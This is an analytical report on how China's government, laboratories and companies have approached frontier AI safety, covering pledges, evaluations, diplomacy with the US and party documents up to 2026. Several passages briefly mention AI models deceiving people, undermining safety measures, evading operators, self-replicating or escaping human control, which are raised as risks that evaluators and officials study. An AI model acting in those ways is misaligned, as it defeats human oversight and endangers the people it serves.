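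CAICT found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine medium risk. Most of the results it has reported are anonymous, as ChinAI notes, so customers often can't tell which company did badly. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring of frontier models that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

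The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI and Mistral had signed the stricter Seoul text in 2024. Signing evidently did not guarantee good practice, so the weaker wording of the Chinese pledge cannot by itself explain DeepSeek's failing grade.

### Shanghai AI Lab's framework

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published the most detailed Chinese plan for managing frontier risk, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets out how a developer should monitor and manage severe risks, and the two organisations also used it to analyse a range of Chinese and foreign models. Shanghai AI Lab is state-backed and had signed neither company pledge.

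A little over a year earlier, the same laboratory had released InternLM2 without results on safety benchmarks. Now it was studying subjects that Chinese evaluators had rarely examined, such as strategic deception and the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its researchers used Inspect, the British AI safety institute's testing software. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw the work as a sign that Chinese risk evaluations were becoming more like British and American ones in both the risks they covered and their methods.

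Chinese developers had a usable template in the framework, which any of them could have adapted, and much of the foreign work behind it was also public. But the laboratory had no authority over companies, and a state-backed institute can publish a list of its models' dangers more easily than a start-up that has to sell its models. Concordia AI's role also calls for some caution, because it helped write the framework and is the main source of information on how Chinese companies are doing.

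### Why companies were cautious

Chinese law determined what safety work AI companies had to do. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a company had to pass an assessment that tested mainly for forbidden content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) explains that the 2023 rules on generative AI also require providers to act promptly when they find illegal content or misuse, correct the problem and inform the authorities. Testing whether a model could deceive its developers did not replace any of these requirements or bring a company closer to a launch.

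An American company that promised in 2024 to report dangerous incidents was often filling a gap in the law, whereas a Chinese company already had some reporting duties. Chinese companies that made only short voluntary pledges were therefore still constrained, though regulators had put most of the pressure on them in other areas.

Competition gave companies another reason to hold back, because a promise to stop development is a bigger sacrifice for a company that is trying to catch up. The Seoul text applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a developer slightly behind could argue that the hardest promises did not yet apply to it. By January 2025, however, Singer thought that Chinese companies were clearly producing models at the frontier, especially open-source ones. The argument is convenient for a developer that really is behind, but it is not entirely wrong,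 since the first model to gain a dangerous ability will probably be one of the strongest. It is weaker for an open model, because the developer cannot withdraw it after release.

Some commercial interests favoured safety commitments. Zhipu sold mainly to businesses, and an international safety pledge may have reassured them. Concordia AI expected independent safety ratings to matter more as Chinese companies expanded abroad. But a bad rating from a foreign non-profit threatens a company less than an investigation by its domestic regulator. In July 2026 the CAC announced the first results of a campaign over data security and harmful content in AI applications. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security* (2026) lists the companies involved as Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek. All five had signed the AIIA pledge.

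## How human control of AI became a theme of Chinese diplomacy

In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to stop AI at critical moments. Three months later Xi Jinping included human control of AI in a statement of China's position on the technology, and in November 2024 he and President Joe Biden applied the idea to nuclear weapons. Chinese officials usually combined it with demands for equal access to AI for developing countries and a leading role for the United Nations. Their statements about safety can therefore be read as a means to diplomatic ends, and separating the safety concerns from those ends takes some care.

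### From an expert committee to Xi Jinping

At the Security Council's meeting on AI in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld". He wanted governments to set up systems to warn of and respond to risks, to test AI more thoroughly and to ensure human control, so that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He also warned that terrorists or extremists might misuse AI. Concordia AI read the remarks on human control as a sign that the government knew and cared about extreme risks.

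Zhang also spoke about access to AI. He accused a "certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and maliciously obstructing other countries' progress, a common Chinese complaint about the United States. He called for narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries and for governing AI through the UN.

Zhang's two ideas about control, the stop button and the human in charge, both appear in the Ethical Norms that advisers to the Ministry of Science and Technology had published in 2021. Zeng Yi, one of those advisers, spoke at the same Security Council meeting. The ideas in Zhang's speech may have come from the advisers, but a stop button is obvious enough that his staff could have thought of it themselves.

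The resemblance is much closer in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment and construction abroad. The ministry's expert advisers had written "ensure that AI is always under human control". The head of state now backed nearly the same instruction, in an initiative that calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

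On severe risk, the initiative also supports, in Concordia AI's summary, a system for testing AI according to its level of risk, efforts to make AI more explainable, and joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. On development, it asks countries to respect one another's sovereignty over AI and give every country equal rights to develop and use it. It supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI, with more say for developing countries.

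These aims are compatible, but human control requires action by every developer, including Chinese ones, while equal rights mostly require action by the countries that hold the best technology and restrict its export. The initiative gives developers no test for whether they have kept control of a system, so China could promote it abroad without first changing anything at home.

### China at Bletchley

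Two weeks after Xi's announcement, Britain held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, whose ministry's advisers had written the 2021 norms. Wu cited Xi's initiative and repeated the call for AI to remain under human control, which was politically safe to say to foreign officials because Xi had just said it himself. He also asked for developing countries to have a stronger voice and said China was willing to "enhance our dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides".

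China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of scientists studying frontier AI safety and to maintain a global dialogue. This was a bigger step than repeating the phrase about control, because the declaration addresses frontier AI by name and China had not written it alone. However, it commits the signatories only to research and dialogue, not to limits on any model. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said he was pleased that China had signed the same text as everyone else and called this "a good start".

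### Davos, Geneva and Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, where he described human control over AI as a red line, according to Concordia AI. This was a general principle, while the scientists who met in Beijing two months later named specific abilities, such as self-replication, that a regulator might test for.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang raised the subject again at Davos a year after Li. He compared safety measures to the brakes on a car and called disorderly competition over AI a "gray rhino", a Chinese policy term for a danger that is likely and large. He also thought governments could learn from the UN's work on nuclear security and biosafety. Li and Ding were speaking to foreign executives and politicians, but both ranked far above the vice minister at Bletchley. Ding also oversees China's science and technology programme.

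In May 2024 Xi and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, included AI governance in a joint statement, which gave China a way to take part in the summit that France was preparing for February 2025. The same month, Chinese and American officials met in Geneva for their governments' first dialogue on AI, which Xi and Biden had announced the previous November.

It is hard to judge what the Geneva meeting achieved. Concordia AI thinks the two sides may have discussed catastrophic misuse and loss of control, because the director of the American AI Safety Institute took part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the prospects for new talks, is more critical. A White House official and a State Department envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Asia Society considers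 them generalists who had neither the technical capacity to assess frontier models nor authority over them. The institute director's presence does not refute that, since he or she was only one member of the delegation. In August, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports. The channel ended with the change of administration in Washington.

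China hosted its own meeting that July, the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Li Qiang called for better governance of AI, ministers and officials from more than 30 countries discussed "bottom lines" for safety, and the conference published the Shanghai Declaration. On severe risk, the declaration advocates preventing hackers and terrorists from misusing AI. Governments find it easy to agree on this danger because the culprits are outsiders, whereas a promise to prevent loss of control would be more awkward because it would apply to their own laboratories.

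### The two General Assembly resolutions

The United States and China each led a resolution on AI through the UN General Assembly in 2024, and each co-sponsored the other's.

| | Led by the United States, March 2024 | Led by China, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | "Capacity-building", or helping countries develop and use AI |
| Co-sponsors | More than 120 countries, as well as China | More than 140 countries, as well as the United States |
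| Safety | Testing and evaluation; third-party reporting of misuse | Safeguards against malicious use |
| Development | Digital divides | Digital divides; more sharing of technology; training data in more languages |

The two texts overlap more than their titles suggest, since both cover misuse and digital divides. But the American text has more detail on how to check AI systems, and the Chinese text has more on how to spread them.

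General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so neither country risked much by supporting the other's. China's backing for the American text on testing and trustworthiness made it harder to dismiss these as Western preoccupations. China gained American support at the UN, the forum it prefers, for its claim that any discussion of AI governance should include access to AI. By backing the Chinese text, the United States also avoided voting against help for poor countries. It could endorse technology sharing in general while still restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and China could endorse testing while still testing chatbots mainly for forbidden content.

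The exchange did improve the tone. China's ambassador called the resolutions complementary and acknowledged the "positive role" of the United States, a year after Zhang attacked the "certain developed country".

China followed its resolution with an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, which Wang Yi announced at the UN in September 2024. The plan offers developing countries joint research, exchanges, and help with AI literacy and data. It also addresses safety, supporting "global, interoperable AI risk assessment frameworks" and joint risk assessments. In December China created a "Group of Friends" for capacity-building but gave few details of the group's plans. Outside the UN, it agreed on a working group with Russia and opened an AI centre in Beijing for the BRICS group of large emerging economies. CAICT carries out the centre's work. With one exception, China had done nothing this concrete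 on human control by the end of 2024.

### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Zeng Yi had asked the Security Council for much the same thing 16 months earlier. Sullivan saw the statement as a foundation for further work on nuclear risk and AI safety. As late as mid-2026, Asia Society called it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

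The Lima statement is concrete because it specifies one decision and who must make it, but it is also narrow. It concerns a task that governments should not hand to an AI system, whereas the ambassador's stop button and Xi's instruction to developers concern whether people can control such a system at all. Either country could keep a president or general in charge of its missiles and still build a model that nobody could shut down. The statement also provides no way to check compliance, and neither government is likely to let the other inspect its nuclear command system.

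The statement appealed to China because it addressed a catastrophic danger without affecting any AI company or calling for any developer to slow down. It appealed to the United States for the same reason, which may be why it was the one proposal about human control that the two countries could agree on.

### Talks with the Trump administration

President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start a new governmental dialogue on AI around their Beijing summit in May 2026. China announced it as a formal result of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement in the following weeks. Details came in September, around Xi's state visit to the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, lead the dialogue, which is part of the two countries' trade talks. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) reported that the two sides had held a first session,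 would hold another by the end of November and had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The two governments announced this in nearly identical words, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The main difference is that the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for all AI, while the Chinese government calls it an "AI Dialogue".

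The fullest idea of what the Chinese side wanted next comes from *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. It said the two countries first had to agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control. They then had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if a country failed to do so. It argued that without reports there would be no collection of cases to learn from, and it asked for more countries to have a say. The commentary is not a negotiating text, but it is far more specific than anything in the 2023 speeches, and it treats a model escaping its developers as an event that officials should prepare for.

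Progress was hard for outsiders to see. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been technical-level conversations but "we don't have anything to announce on it", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

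Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The phrase had hardly changed since the expert committee's norms five years earlier and Xi's own initiative three years earlier. But in 2023 Xi had given the task to developers, and now he was proposing it as joint work for two governments.

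Bessent described the meeting's main result differently. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he said that both leaders want people involved in any military decision that AI makes. He then said more narrowly that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which might not cover a single drone strike, as his first version would. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because a person can be involved just by approving a machine's recommendations in seconds.

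Either version would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. For now, it is safer to treat the reported agreement as an American description of what the leaders said than as a second Lima statement. Neither Xinhua nor Reuters mentions a second session of the AI dialogue, although one was due that month.

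The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails, and he used the APEC summit to oppose global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

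Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that the dialogue can be useful even on these terms. He does not expect binding agreements for now, but wants "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two share some of what they learn, such as how to test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade its operator. Some of this could help a rival build better AI, so he proposes weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to have it. The effects of real techniques can't be measured this precisely, but officials can still apply the principle case by case.

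Sheehan also warns against a bargain in which China offers more safety in return for chips. That danger is more serious because the new dialogue is part of the trade talks. AI is seventh on the commerce ministry's list of ten results from September, between financial services and an extension of the tariff truce. Negotiators who spend most of their time trading concessions may find it natural to do the same with AI.

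Asia Society worries about competence. The successor to the AI Safety Institute has more experience of testing frontier models than any other American body, but it has no power to regulate them. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network that does not test models itself. He Lifeng and Bessent have the authority that the Geneva delegations lacked, but neither runs an institution that can judge whether a model is dangerous. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

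### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China pursued the other half of Xi's 2023 initiative separately. On 17 July 2026 Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan but no major Western democracy (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). Xi presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South" for a greater say in the rules. He promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and urged governments to embrace open-source AI.

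A thousand training places a year for all the world's developing countries is a modest start, but the promise fits the 2024 capacity-building plan much better than it fits the speeches about stop buttons. The organisation is also poorly placed to deal with loss of control over frontier AI, because it cannot bind American developers while the United States stays out, so China needs the bilateral dialogue to address that risk.

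The new organisation's relationship with the UN is less settled. Xi's initiative had proposed that countries discuss an international AI institution within the UN framework. The organisation is based in China and draws its staff from Chinese ministries, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch. Two months later, a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was asked whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. He replied that China still wants the UN to be the "main channel", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

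## How AI safety entered Communist Party documents

China's leaders instruct their officials through party documents, such as accounts of Politburo meetings and decisions of the Central Committee, while they use Davos and the United Nations to address foreigners. In April 2023 the leaders mentioned the risks of general-purpose AI in part of one sentence. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety, and in July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke in public about losing control of AI. The leaders did not say exactly which dangers they meant, so readers have to infer much of this from their wording, what else they mentioned alongside AI, and how official commentators explained it.

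### Two meetings in spring 2023

The Politburo met on 28 April 2023 to discuss the economy. The official account, Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023), is mostly about weak demand, housing, local government debt and jobs. In its one sentence on AI, the leaders called for "attaching importance to artificial general intelligence" and for work to "foster an innovation-friendly environment and ward off risks".

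The official English leaves out the word "development", which appears in the Chinese text. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* prints the Chinese beside a closer translation, in which the leaders attach importance to both the development of general AI and the prevention of risks. The Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, can mean either a machine with humanlike intelligence or a general-purpose system like the models behind ChatGPT.

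GovAI, a British research centre, identifies this as the first Politburo account to promote general AI, so both the enthusiasm and the caution were new. Beijing's city government followed with plans to support general AI and large models. Che reports in *Chinese leader Xi Jinping urges country to seize opportunities in artificial intelligence* that Xi returned to the subject within a fortnight and urged the country to use AI to modernise industry.

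On 30 May Xi chaired the National Security Commission, the party's top body for security policy. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), the commission told officials to protect political security, improve "the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence", and prepare for "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios".

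The extreme cases come in an earlier passage about national security as a whole, not AI specifically. AI appears right after political security, which in party usage means above all the security of the party's own rule. Xinhua's Chinese account lists networks, data and AI without commas between them, as if they were one administrative field. AP's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023) put AI in the headline, although AI takes up only a few words of the official account.

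China's top leaders had connected AI with risk within six months of ChatGPT's release. But a fear of chatbots spreading forbidden opinions explains their words at least as well as a fear of catastrophe does, and regulators acted on the fear of forbidden opinions first.

### What party audiences read

Gao Wen, a co-author of the 2021 paper on catastrophic risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), had unusually good access to the party. As of August 2024 he was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI, according to Sheehan.

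Gao's writing also reached more ordinary audiences. In December 2023 a newsletter for teachers in Shuangliu, a district of Chengdu, recommended his article on frontier AI and "high-quality development", the party's term for growth that is better, not just faster. The newsletter listed the article directly after a speech by Xi. In May 2025 a study list for party committees and branches at Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) made Xi's latest remarks on AI compulsory and included another of Gao's articles, on seizing AI's "historic opportunity", as optional reading.

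Judging by their titles, both articles were mainly about growth. At WAIC in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety. Gao had the best-documented access to the Politburo of any scientist, but by then he was less alarmed than Yao or Zhou. This makes it hard to trace the leadership's later warnings to him, although he may have said more in private.

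Security officials talked more about AI's dangers, but mostly about dangers other than frontier AI safety. Concordia AI collected their statements in *The State of AI Safety in China*. In September 2023 the minister of state security, who heads China's main civilian intelligence agency, called generative AI "an important tool for cognitive and public opinion warfare". Two months later the ministry warned on social media of data theft, cyberattacks, data poisoning, and threats to the economy and the armed forces. In January 2024 it grouped AI with quantum technology, space, the deep sea and biology as areas of "non-traditional security". Concordia AI thinks this term suggests more interest in working with other countries.

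An engineer on a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, was more direct, writing that loss of control of AI could be an existential risk for humanity. But most of the engineer's article was about generative AI's threat to political, military, economic and network security.

Security experts were still combining these worries two years later. In an interview covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, named two global dangers: losing control of advanced systems that teach themselves, and a strategic misjudgment between great powers. She also accused the United States of using AI models for cognitive warfare.

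Officials responsible for technology had a different priority. Yin Hejun, the minister of science and technology, wrote in a magazine overseen by the CAC that AI was the "new focus of global great power competition". He wanted "equal emphasis on development and governance" but also used the slogan "development is the greatest security". If falling behind is the greatest danger, a safety rule that slows Chinese developers can look like a threat to security. The slogan leaves room for safety measures, but they are easier to defend when they do little to slow development.

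### Little sign of priority in May 2024

At Davos in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI a red line. In May, Concordia AI concluded that China's top leaders were promoting faster AI development and stronger safety/security at home "without apparent focus on frontier AI safety issues".

Concordia AI had examined that spring's main political texts and events. The government's annual work report introduced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI applications, but did not mention AGI or large models. Li and the head of the National Development and Reform Commission each visited AI laboratories. In public materials from these visits, Concordia AI found only one brief reference to AI safety, on a slide that the Beijing Academy of AI had prepared for Li. Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of keeping AI under human control, but in an interview and as a matter of international governance.

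Concordia AI promotes AI safety and had reason to report that the leaders cared about it, so this finding deserves some weight. It rests only on public evidence, and officials may already have been drafting the sentence that appeared two months later. Still, anyone who relied on Li's words at Davos would have overestimated how much priority AI safety had gained domestically.

### The Third Plenum sentence

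The Central Committee held its Third Plenum from 15 to 18 July 2024. The plenum's decision is a 50-page document with 300 reform measures to be completed by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. Half a sentence in the decision is about AI safety.

The Chinese clause is 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The official translation, by 中央党史和文献研究院, the party's institute for its history and documents, is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Chinese word for "safety" can also mean "security". "Oversight" is a little weak, because the Chinese word, *jianguan*, is also the usual one for the regulation of banks or medicines.

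*Anquan* means both safety and security, so the translators had to decide how to translate it each time it appeared. In the same numbered item, they wrote "workplace safety", "food and drug safety" and "cybersecurity". They translated the biological term with both words, as "biosafety and biosecurity". For AI they chose "safety", whereas translators of some earlier documents had chosen "security", as Concordia AI points out.

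This choice is better evidence of how the party wanted foreigners to read the clause than of how Chinese officials understood it. In January 2025, Zhang Qizi and Li Wei (2025), two economists at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, used the same clause in the title of an article. Their English title translates it as "Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System". They presented such a system partly as a necessary response to AI's risks and partly as a way to remove institutional obstacles to economic growth.

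The clause's meaning is clearer from its position at the end of item 51, on public security, in the part of the decision about national security.

| Subject in item 51 | What the leaders plan to do, in the official English |
|---|---|
| Major public emergencies | "improve" the response and support system |
| Disasters | "strengthen" prevention, mitigation and relief |
| Workplace safety | improve the search for risks and the tracing of liability |
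| Food and drug safety | "refine" the system of responsibility |
| Biosafety and biosecurity | "refine" monitoring, early warning and risk control |
| Cybersecurity | "strengthen" the system |
| AI safety | "institute" oversight systems |

AI was the only subject in the table for which the leaders wanted to set up a system rather than improve or strengthen existing arrangements. By then China had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, so the leaders apparently did not regard those rules as a system for AI safety. This inference depends on a single verb, however, and a ministry could also "institute" a system by putting existing measures under a new name.

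Sheehan concludes from the position of the clause that it refers to large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He says "with confidence" that it does not refer to the content that generative AI produces, because the decision covers that in another section. He is probably right about the main meaning. But the clause shares a sentence with cybersecurity, a term that Chinese officials have often used to include the control of public opinion. The CAC, which polices online content, was also an obvious candidate to build any new system. Officials could easily apply the instruction to content when they carried it out, even if the leaders meant something else.

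The text's structure also makes two other narrow readings unlikely. A call for independence from foreign chips would belong with the passages on technology, and a concern about autonomous weapons would belong in the separate part on defence.

The leaders did not say which threats to public safety they had in mind. Possible threats included a crash involving a fleet of driverless taxis, a cyberattack on a power grid, a pathogen designed with a model's help, and a model that escaped its developers' control. The leaders also did not say whether they wanted a law, a new agency, compulsory tests or a licence for powerful models. The nearby reference to biosecurity suggests that they were thinking about severe harm, but they mentioned food safety in the same item.

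China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) concludes that AI safety had moved rapidly up the party's agenda, but also reports commentators' complaint that the decision had few specifics. The call for new oversight in a document of this rank showed that the leaders considered AI safety more important than they had in the spring, but they had not yet defined it.

### How the party explained the sentence

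Party publishers issue study materials to help officials understand and carry out a decision. The materials for this plenum included a book of a hundred questions and answers from two presses, one under the party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department, according to Interpret: China, a translation project in Washington. The official commentaries on AI differed noticeably.

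- An official explainer, which Sheehan describes, referred to AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". It did not explicitly mention frontier risks.
- A party study guide, which Concordia AI summarises, emphasised that development must not come at the price of safety. It called for "forward-looking prevention and constraint-based guidance".
- An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, stressed the potential dangers of large models. It called for research into "frontier safety technology" and into the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models", in Sheehan's translation.

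The first two closely follow the government's 2017 AI plan, which named the same three risks and called for prevention and guidance in much the same words. Officials explaining a new instruction in 2024 were therefore reusing language that predated large chatbots. This weakens the case that everybody who worked on the plenum materials had a new danger in mind. The study guide's point that development must not come at the expense of safety is more interesting because it is in tension with the slogan that development is the greatest security.

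Only the *People's Daily* article clearly supports reading the decision as being about frontier AI, and it has less authority than the decision. An article in that paper shows that an idea is acceptable and probably has backing somewhere in the system, but ministries don't have to follow what the article says.

Other official media discussed similar dangers. In July 2024 Xinhua published an article on the risk of AI agents deceiving people, undermining safety measures and escaping human control. In November the *People's Daily* gave a page to three expert essays on AI oversight. The one about agents gave less dramatic examples: several agents together setting off a stock market crash, a system manipulating its users' emotions, and problems when agents act in the physical world.

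By 2025 the subject had also reached the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral researcher there, used the idea of an AI "Chernobyl accident" to argue that ordinary risk management was too narrow because it controls a harmful process and its immediate result but neglects who or what caused the harm and how the harm continues afterwards. Weng proposed rules to make algorithms transparent, set safety thresholds, plan for the worst case and build in spare capacity so that one failure would not bring down a whole system. A final group of rules would prevent harm from passing to later generations. Weng's examples of such harm were energy consumption, "ethical debts" and the breakdown of society.

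### Xi's "unprecedented" risks

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first on the subject since Gao lectured in 2018. The topic was AI's "development and regulation", and the official Chinese account uses the same word for regulation, *jianguan*, as the plenum decision. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University gave the lecture.

Xi first addressed weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, and called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) likewise leads with self-reliance and practical applications. Later in the session, Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as unprecedented opportunities. He asked for technical monitoring, early risk warnings and emergency response, and for faster work on laws and ethical guidelines.

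Specialists disagreed about how much was new. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called this Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little the message had changed. The published account did not mention large language models, agents or AGI. Zheng specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition, not in the systems that had transformed the field.

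Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI took a middle position. They pointed out that the leadership had never before called AI's risks unprecedented, and that such accounts rarely devote a whole paragraph to safety. But the 2021 Ethical Norms and a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan already referred to similar mechanisms, and Xi named no specific danger. They concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. This seems the best reading, because the evidence for a change is in emphasis and practical measures, and Toner's objection is about the subject matter.

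Singer also saw foreign influence in Xi's remark that AI could be a "global public good", a phrase from the scientists' Venice statement. The resemblance is weaker than it looks, because the scientists applied the phrase to AI *safety* while Xi applied it to AI itself, which makes his remark an argument for spreading the technology.

### A legal article and a five-year plan

The first changes to national law were modest. In January 2025 the party's annual conference on law enforcement and legislation called for laws to fill gaps in fields including AI. On 28 October China revised its Cybersecurity Law for the first time since 2017 and added an Article 20 on AI. Under the article, the state is to support research, provide data and computing power, improve ethics guidelines, and strengthen risk monitoring, evaluation and safety/security oversight. Another clause encourages the use of AI in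 cybersecurity work.

Article 20 brought the plenum's idea of oversight into a national statute, but Concordia AI points out that it gives AI developers no new duties. It is in a chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the state will do. A company that trained a model able to plan cyberattacks would not break Article 20 by releasing it. Legislators had added AI to an existing law. Experts had written drafts of a separate AI law, and officials were still preparing one.

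The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which sets priorities up to 2030, shows how much more the leadership had to say about using AI. The plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). It includes the AI+ programme, national computing clusters and a call to explore paths towards general-purpose AI, for which it uses the same Chinese term as the Politburo did in April 2023. Nine specialists wrote about what stood out in the plan's treatment of technology, and none picked out measures against catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

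Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, drew attention to "trigger-based regulation", which the plan recommends in its chapter on new industries. Under this approach, regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly when a concrete risk appears. It suits frequent, limited harms such as fraud, because officials can learn from the first cases what to prohibit, but it is poorly suited to a danger whose first case could be a disaster. It is also hard to reconcile with the study guide's "forward-looking prevention". Zhang's examples were the internet economy and generative AI, so the approach was not limited to robots and medicines.

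In the two highest-ranking texts issued in the two years after the plenum, a national law and a five-year plan, officials added far more detail on development than on oversight. The plenum's measures are not due until 2029, so it is too early to call the oversight clause a failure.

### "Loss of control"

In January 2026 Xi warned of loss of control at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. In July he applied the phrase to AI in his keynote address at WAIC in Shanghai, his first appearance there in person. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech that this was his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

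The word Xi used, *shikong* (失控), is less ambiguous than the older "controllable", which could also mean under political control or independent of foreign suppliers. A system that goes out of control has presumably malfunctioned or escaped. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which Arcesati sees as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the design of models as well as the consequences of using them. Xi asked for AI laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response, much as he had in April 2025.

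Arcesati still doubts that Xi meant what AI safety researchers abroad usually mean. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theoretical journal used a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's judgment and power. On that view, people could gradually lose control by leaving too many decisions to machines, even if the machines worked exactly as their makers intended. Some Western researchers worry about this too, so the broader meaning does not exclude extreme risk. But it would lead to different policies, because testing AI systems for self-replication, for example, would not stop officials from relying on them instead of thinking for themselves.

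Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place, whereas earlier speeches by Chinese leaders tended to mention it near the end or in a brief list with other matters. Xi had also discussed it at some length at a national science conference a few days before. In Lu's view, Chinese leaders could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind. As the models approached the frontier, the risk became more immediate, and China also had more to gain from showing foreign customers that it took the risk seriously. Lu leaves open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic.

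In the same speech, Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China nevertheless expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. According to Lu, as of July 2026 China still focused on the safety of applications and imposed only modest requirements on the models themselves.

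## Rules, standards and tests: what regulators began to measure

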